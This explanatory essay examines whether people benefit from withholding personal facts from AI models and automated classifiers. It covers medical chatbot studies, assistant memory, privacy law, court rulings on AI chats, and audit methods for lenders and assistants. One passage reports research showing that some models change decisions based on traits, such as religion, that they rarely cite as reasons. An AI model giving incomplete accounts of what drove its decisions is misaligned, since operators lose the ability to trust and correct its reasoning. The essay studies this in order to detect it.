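Many personal facts should change an assistant's answer. For example, someone who is pregnant needs different advice about painkillers. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models advised consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of those to clinicians about the same cases. Much of that difference is sensible because clinicians are professionals themselves.

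Other differences are harder to justify. *MIRA* (2026), which compared answers to equivalent medical questions in English and Chinese, found that models can give people less useful information depending on the language and style of their question and how much they seem to know about health. People can't easily withhold these details, because the wording of the question reveals them.

The best evidence on missing context comes from an experiment with older models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to imagine happening at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a method of their choice, usually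 an internet search.

When given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than people without them. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without them.

Missing information accounts for only part of this gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations. So about 26 of the 60 percentage points were lost before a correct suggestion appeared, either because participants left something out or because the model misread what they wrote. The remaining 34 points were lost afterwards, when participants did not include a correct suggestion in their answers.

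The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. One participant seems to have held back details on purpose to test the model's suggestions against them later. The others had no evident reason to hide anything, since the symptoms were not their own. Most of them probably did not know which details mattered.

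This kind of omission needs a different remedy from strategic withholding. Promising users that honesty will never hurt them does not tell them which symptoms to report. An assistant can instead ask about symptoms, as a good doctor does. Because of the model selection curse, even a well-meaning program can sometimes serve people better when they hide a trait, but an assistant cannot take into account a symptom the user never mentions.

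Newer models may ask better questions, but randomized trials that test them with ordinary users are hard to find. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* examines 116,890 sessions from January to August 2025 on Symptomate, a public symptom-checking website where visitors could choose between a structured questionnaire and a chat with a language model. A questionnaire prompts people for facts they might forget, but people who prefer one may differ in health and age from those who prefer to chat, so comparing the two groups cannot show which method draws out more complete information. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mostly on people's reports of their own views and use.

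### Assistants that remember

A person can mention a diagnosis in a conversation about medication and leave it out of one about planning a trip. An assistant with a memory may carry the diagnosis from the first conversation into the second.

A useful disclosure can become harmful if the assistant applies it to every request. Suppose a user with a medical diagnosis makes 100 requests, 10 of them about health. Using the diagnosis improves each health answer by 20 points but lowers each of the others by 3 points, roughly the average loss in Yildirim's experiment. If the assistant uses the diagnosis only for the health questions, the user gains 200 points in total. If it uses the diagnosis everywhere, the other 90 answers lose 270 points, leaving the user 70 points worse off than if they had said nothing. A developer could restore the incentive to disclose, without improving the model, by letting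 users limit a fact to one subject.

An assistant's memory can also make it harder for users to withhold information. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studied assistants that keep summaries of earlier conversations and found a loop between what they remember and what users reveal. A clue in a summary leads the assistant to mention a personal trait, ask about it or tailor an answer to it. The user then confirms the trait, declines to discuss it or leaves the remark uncorrected, and the next summary records that reaction. When the researchers removed only the mentions of traits from an answer, most of the answer's effect on the user's next message disappeared.

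Users declined to answer more often when the trait was sensitive, and declining shifted the system's next guess toward the sensitive trait. As in unraveling, where people infer bad news from silence, a person who refuses to say whether they have a diagnosis may make the assistant more likely to infer that they do. They would reveal less if the assistant had never raised the subject.

### Health records and privacy law

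In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. The company said it would store these conversations apart from others and not use them to train its main models. Connecting a record solves part of the problem Bean and colleagues found, because the assistant no longer depends on what the user remembers to mention. But the record also contains facts the user might have chosen to leave out.

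The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), protects people less here than many would expect. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle records for them, but generally not to a company that receives a record because the patient chose to send it. If a patient copies a file from a hospital to a consumer app, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but usually not the app's.

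Other laws fill some of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their own privacy promises, and its rules require many health apps to tell users about data breaches. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires a company to get consent before collecting health data it does not need for the service the customer requested. A user's protection therefore depends on where they live and what the company has promised.

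Even if HIPAA applied to a conversation with a chatbot, it would not keep that conversation out of court, since it allows hospitals to hand over records when a judge orders it. Conversations with a therapist have stronger protection. In 1996, the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for licensed psychotherapists, a rule that lets people keep certain communications out of evidence. Someone who tells a chatbot what they would tell a therapist cannot count on the same protection.

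### Chats as evidence

In 2026, US courts began to decide whether privilege covers conversations with AI about legal problems. The two relevant protections are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform (Rakoff, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* reports that Heppner used the public version of Claude while under investigation and later gave the results to his lawyers, who conceded that they had not asked him to use it. The lawyers tried to withhold 31 documents. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking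 AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* concludes that such chats are "no more privileged than a Google search".

The government found Heppner's chats by searching his own devices under a warrant. A promise by Anthropic to keep the chats confidential would not have affected that search.

Other courts have been more protective. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* discusses two cases, *Warner* and *Morgan*, about people who represented themselves. In *Morgan*, the court held that people do not automatically waive work-product protection by using AI, because an opponent is very unlikely to see the material unless legal process compels its release. It cited *Warner* for the view that AI programs are "tools, not persons". Gil (2026), in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, reports that a Texas court in a commercial dispute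 also found a consultation with ChatGPT privileged.

These rulings leave users with little certainty, because the result may depend on their legal situation, the kind of protection they claim and the court. The cases also concern legal advice, so they give little reassurance to someone who has told an assistant about a drug habit or an affair.

A provider's objection may not keep a chat private. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ordered the publication of chats by an 18-year-old who killed eight people in British Columbia in February. OpenAI had fought to keep them secret in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the province. Few users' chats would attract comparable public interest.

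For an ordinary user, the decision comes down to a comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that someone uses the disclosure against them and $H$ the harm if that happens, measured in the same units as the quality of the answer. Disclosing is worthwhile if

$$f(x)-f(x|_S)>p\,H.$$

If a better answer is worth $20 and the harm would be $50,000, disclosing a fact is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 2,500. For most questions about a rash or a sore knee, the chance is surely far lower. The court cases that the Washington Post counted are very few compared with the number of chatbot users, even if many others went unnoticed. But the risk varies widely, and a person in a custody dispute or under criminal investigation may be right to withhold a fact that almost anyone else could safely share.

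### What people hold back

Surveys show that many users worry about the privacy of their chats, but it is harder to establish how often this worry leads them to withhold information. Chat logs contain only what people typed, and surveys capture only the omissions that respondents remember and are willing to admit. Researchers could learn more by comparing the chats of consenting patients with their medical records.

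Some users may instead reveal too much. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), fluent and apparently empathetic replies may encourage disclosure. A person might withhold a diagnosis and still mention their employer, town and children's names.

General advice to share less would protect such people but give them worse answers. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) recommends teaching people to weigh the benefits of a disclosure against its risks. It also suggests that assistants show which personal details influenced an answer. A user could then see that a diagnosis changed the advice about medication but not a travel plan, and leave it out when planning their next trip.

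## Finding and removing the incentive in a deployed system

An operator can find out before its users do whether its system rewards omission. The operator takes complete records of real people, deletes what each person could have left out, and checks whether that person's result improves. If the classifier is truthful, these deletions never improve anyone's result.

### The deletion audit

1. List every field a person can leave out, including any that the form calls required but the software accepts blank.
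2. Draw a random sample of records from people who had no reason to hide anything, such as those who applied before the field counted.
3. For each record, make every version that some combination of deletions would produce.
4. Run each version through the whole live system, including its fill-in values, special rules and cutoffs.
5. Compare each person's best result with the result for their full record. Report the share who gain, how much they gain, and how many decisions change.

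The choice of records matters because past applicants may already have hidden their bad scores. The records would then contain mostly good scores, and deleting those would not seem to help any applicant.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 100 points. Some points come from base features, and applicants can also report a second credit score (10 to 30 points), years in their current job (0 to 20) and savings (0 to 20). If one of these is blank, the lender fills in the average, which is worth 20 points for the credit score and 10 for either of the others. If two or three are blank, it uses a short scorecard that ignores any remaining optional answer and adds 45 points to the base features, because past applicants with short forms repaid well. Each of the three optional fields can be filled in or left blank, so each record has eight versions.

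| Applicant | Base points | Points for score, job, savings | Full record | Best with one deletion | Best of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 10, 15, 15 | 102 | 112 | 112 |
| B | 58 | 10, 12, 12 | 92 | 102 | 103 |
| C | 56 | 21, 11, 11 | 99 | 98 | 101 |
| D | 50 | 30, 15, 15 | 110 | 105 | 110 |
| E | 40 | 10, 5, 5 | 60 | 70 | 85 |

Four of the five applicants can gain 2 to 25 points by omitting answers. A gets the loan anyway and E never does, so omission changes the decision only for B and C. If points also set the interest rate, A benefits too, by getting a lower rate. Testing one omission at a time would reveal B's gain but not C's, which requires omitting two answers.

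### When there are too many versions to score

With ten optional fields, each record has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ versions, so auditing 10,000 records takes about 10 million scores. A computer can calculate that many scores with a points system in minutes. With a language model that costs one cent per application, the audit would cost about $100,000. Searches that score fewer versions cost less but can miss some of the gains from withholding information.

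| Search | Versions scored per record | Gains it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,024 | none for that record |
| Single deletions | 11 | those that need two or more blanks |
| Greedy search | at most 56 | those where every first step hurts |
| 100 random combinations | 101 | those that few combinations produce |

Greedy search deletes the field whose removal raises the total most, then repeats this with the remaining fields until no deletion raises the total. For applicant C it would stop at once, because deleting any one field lowers the total from 99 to 98.

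Random sampling can find such cases, depending on how many combinations help. If 50 of the 1,023 incomplete versions help, 100 random draws will almost certainly include one of them. If only one helps, the chance of drawing it is about 10%. When a coin flip decides each deletion, most versions have four to six blanks, and only about 5% of the incomplete versions have one or two. People are most likely to try those, so the auditor should sample each number of blanks separately.

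A practical compromise is to score every combination of deletions for a few hundred records, note which deletions help most often, and try those on the rest. If the system only adds up points and has no special rules for blanks, testing single deletions is enough.

Even an exhaustive search covers only the records in the sample. If nobody gains in a random sample of 1,000 records, the share of people who would gain could still be as high as 0.3%. On the other hand, few real applicants will find the best of 1,024 versions, since the subjects in Hagenbach and Salas's experiment made the best choice only about a third of the time. The auditor should report gains from single deletions separately, because people can find those by trial and error.

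### Checking again after launch

The deletion audit measures what people could gain by withholding information, but not whether they withhold it. Krishnaswamy and colleagues expect ordinary models to cause "a rapid change in the distribution of submitted data" once they are in use, though they did not measure this in a live system. An operator can check for this change by recording how often each field is left blank, and the outcomes of people who leave it blank, before and after people learn the rule.

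A lender might accept almost everyone and use the optional score to set the interest rate. It would then see how nearly all applicants repay.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forms with a blank score | 20% | 26% |
| Default rate, blank score | 6% | 9% |
| Default rate, reported score | 7% | 6% |
| Default rate, everyone | 6.8% | 6.8% |

If the original 20% still default at the old rate, the default rate among the additional 6% must be

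$$\frac{26\times 9\%-20\times 6\%}{6}=19\%.$$

The overall rate has not changed, but bad risks seem to have moved from the reported scores to the blanks.

Other causes can produce part of this pattern. An economic downturn would raise defaults both among people who withhold their scores and among people who report them. More applications from recent immigrants, a redesigned form, or a software fault that loses answers would add blanks even if no one were hiding a score. News of a data breach might make people with good and bad scores equally reluctant to share them.

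A comparison group helps to separate these causes. If the lender publishes its rule in one region first, and the share of applicants who leave the second score blank rises by 6 percentage points there and by 2 elsewhere, publishing the rule probably caused only about 4 points of the increase. The increase should also be largest among the people who, according to the deletion audit, had the most to gain. The best evidence is the missing scores themselves. Where the law allows, a lender can buy them for a random sample of applicants who left the field blank and see how many had a second score and how bad it was.

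People may learn the rule slowly, from refusal letters or from each other, so comparing the months just before and after launch can miss the effect. Repeat applications are useful evidence because someone who reports a score, gets refused and reapplies with the field blank has probably worked out the rule.

### Paired prompts for assistants

A chat has no list of optional fields, so an audit of an assistant starts from a set of realistic requests. The auditor writes each request without the personal fact, with it, and with an unrelated fact of about the same length as a control. The control is needed because a harmless biography caused much of the drop in Yildirim's experiment on mental health disclosures. The auditor keeps the rest of the wording the same and runs each version several times because answers vary by chance.

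Graders should score correctness, completeness and refusal separately. An assistant that always leaves out half the answer can have the same average score as one that refuses half the time, but the developer would need to fix different things in each.

Suppose the auditor sends 500 requests twice, once with a disclosure and once without, and checks whether each gets a complete answer. The result is the same in 440 pairs. In 40 pairs only the version without the disclosure gets a complete answer, and in 20 only the version with it does. Disclosure lowers the rate of complete answers by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 60 pairs that differ. If disclosure had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

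Asking a grading model to pick the better of two versions can make it look biased when it is not. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models pairs of résumés in which only one included an extra paragraph of information, such as community activities and interests. When models could not declare a tie, they mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and a comparison with Anglo candidates gave a selection ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs. An auditor should therefore have the model score each version separately, or allow ties and show every pair in both orders.

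A model may also still be able to infer a deleted fact from the rest of the text. In the same study, every résumé listed only English under languages, yet models identified the intended ethnic background 75.7% of the time on average. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. An auditor who removes a diagnosis from a message should check whether the model can still infer it, for example from the name of a drug.

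### Differences that should exist

The assistant should be more cautious when someone with kidney disease asks about ibuprofen, but a grader who looked only at completeness would count that caution against the response. Graders should instead judge the responses to every version of the question, including versions that don't mention the disease, by what would be best for someone who has it. If the same person gets a worse spreadsheet formula after mentioning the disease, the difference is unwarranted.

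A specialist should write down which differences are warranted before anyone sees the results, because almost any difference is easy to justify afterwards. Specialists may disagree about some cases, such as whether an assistant should be more reluctant to explain options trading to someone who has mentioned a gambling problem. The auditor should report these cases separately and not average them with the rest.

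### Finding factors that models do not mention

Paired prompts test only the facts the auditor thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the search for others. Its pipeline gives a language model 30 sample applications, without decisions, and has it propose traits that might affect the decisions. It then writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes a trait and one that removes or reduces it. Another model discards traits whose versions also differ in other ways, a step that eliminated 42% of the proposed traits.

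The pipeline runs the model under test on growing samples of these pairs and applies McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold when there are more traits. It flags a trait if the trait significantly changes decisions but the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

In hiring, loan and admissions decisions by seven models, the pipeline found the gender and race effects that earlier researchers had identified by hand, along with some new effects. Three models approved loans 2 to 5 percentage points more often when the application suggested good English, and two of these also favored a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. An operator who read only the model's stated reasons would probably have missed this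 preference. In a test with 40 secretly planted biases, the pipeline found 34.

The method needs two changes to work as an audit of omission. First, one version in each pair must omit the trait, whereas some of the pipeline's pairs replace "he" with "she", which tests misreporting. Second, the auditor should keep the traits that a model openly cites, which the pipeline discards. Applicants can gain by hiding an employment gap whether or not the model cites it as a reason. This change matters most for models that openly cite many traits, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, for which the pipeline discarded 87% of the traits in the admissions task.

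Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a quality score could replace the yes-or-no decision for open-ended answers. They leave the user to judge whether a trait should matter. The pipeline cannot find a trait that is not on its list of proposed traits, though people can add their own.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive to withhold | Main cost | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
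| Require the field | Removes it | Lost customers | People who have nothing to report |
| Separate "none", "do not know" and "prefer not to say" | Turns some hiding into lying | A longer form | People who tick the wrong box |
| Verify from other sources | Removes it where a record exists | Fees and delays | People whose records contain errors |
| Constrain the model | Removes it | Some accuracy | People who lack the data |
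| Let data only help | Removes it | Lost income | The operator, or whoever funds the discount |
| Drop the field | Removes it for that field | Some accuracy | People whom the field would have helped |
| Limit later use | Reduces fear, but not gains from the decision | Lost uses for the data | The operator |

The lender in the worked example could abolish the short scorecard and give each blank field the fewest points that any reported answer to it can earn (10, 0 and 0). Nobody could then gain by leaving a field blank. But an applicant with 57 base points, 15 points each for job and savings, and no second score would drop from 107 points to 97 and be refused a loan that the old rule granted. Before making this change, the lender should rescore all its naturally incomplete records and count the people who would lose a loan because of it.

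The lender also has to repeat the full audit after any change. If it lowered the fill-in values but kept the short scorecard, B and C could still get the loan by leaving two fields blank. A quick audit would miss this because no single deletion would help any of the five applicants.

Separate boxes for "none", "do not know" and "prefer not to say" give the lender information that a blank does not. An applicant who hides a poor score by ticking "none" has made a false statement, which the lender can check and penalize. Someone who ticks "prefer not to say" has openly declined to answer, and the lender can decide separately how much protection to give that group. But the boxes do little without checks, because people with poor scores will tick "none" if the lender treats it generously and never verifies it.

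Checks can make it possible to keep a useful field that people would otherwise abuse, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show for faked features. In their example, acceptance is worth 1. An applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one whose fake succeeds. If the lender catches a share $p$ of the fakes, faking stops being the cheaper option when

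$$0.2+2p\ge 0.6,$$

which means $p$ must be at least 20%. Catching more than that costs money and leads to more false accusations without deterring anyone else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, whereas society does better with milder penalties and more checks.

Omission is harder to deter than faking because leaving a field blank takes no money or effort. If an applicant with a poor score also has no honest way to qualify, the condition becomes $2p\ge 1$, so the lender would have to catch at least half of all omissions. If the lender only refuses the applicants it catches, they are no worse off than if they had reported the score, so no detection rate below 100% deters them. A lender that can buy the missing score for every applicant avoids the problem, because applicants then gain nothing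 by hiding it.

Dropping fields may reduce accuracy less than expected. In the experiments by Krishnaswamy and colleagues, logistic regression with missing values replaced by averages did better against strategic applicants in all four countries when it used only the four features most closely related to the outcome. When applicants were honest, the extra fields made little difference for this method. A lender should therefore compare models with and without a field on both complete and strategically incomplete forms.

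If the audit finds that leaving a field blank doesn't get people a better decision, but they still do it because they fear how the data will be used later, deleting the answers soon after the decision may help more than changing the model.

### Whether secrecy would be enough

Some operators prefer to keep the rule secret. New York City, for example, does not tell parents how its school admissions algorithm determines a child's chances, partly because officials worry that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure makes harmful gaming a serious threat only if the rule relies on imperfect proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know, people can change those proxies, they gain enough from the change to justify making it, and the change does not make them more deserving.

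Omission can meet these conditions more easily than most of the behavior Cofone and Strandburg (2019) discuss in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, since leaving a field blank takes no effort and changes nothing about the person. But this does not make secrecy effective. As they point out, asking for information already suggests that it counts. An applicant with a very low credit score doesn't need to know the weights to suspect that showing it will hurt. The applicant doesn't know how the lender treats blanks, but one successful application with a blank may be enough to reveal it.

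Secrecy can also hide a biased or careless design, so Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing different things to different audiences. A lender could give the full deletion audit to a regulator and publish its error rates for each group of applicants. Applicants can't work out from error rates which field to leave blank, but large differences between groups would justify demanding more disclosure.

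Keeping the rule secret can even increase the number of mistakes. Shao and colleagues found this for people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers. Such people may keep leaving a field blank because it helped them under an old rule, even though it no longer does. If each classifier gets 90% as much weight as the one that replaced it, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about ten. This result applies to methods that never randomize, and a typical lender might see a much smaller increase.

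Partial secrecy sometimes works better than full disclosure or full secrecy. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the operator announces several possible rules, one of which is real. The simulated users change their features only if every announced rule would then accept them. On artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with one announced rule, 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. But the operator has to design the rule and the uncertainty together. On US employment data, adding uncertainty to a rule trained for full disclosure soon reduced accuracy to 50%.

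This approach works because changing a feature takes effort or money, so people who are unsure of the benefit hold back, but it would deter few omissions. Suppose the lender in the opening example announces that it fills blanks with either 60 or 30. If the applicant with 45 base points reports the score of 40, the lender refuses the loan under both rules. If the applicant leaves the field blank, the lender grants the loan under one rule and refuses it under the other, so the applicant still has an incentive to omit the score.

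Once a lender has removed the reward for leaving questions blank, it can state on the form that a blank never gets more points than an answer. People with poor scores can't exploit this information.
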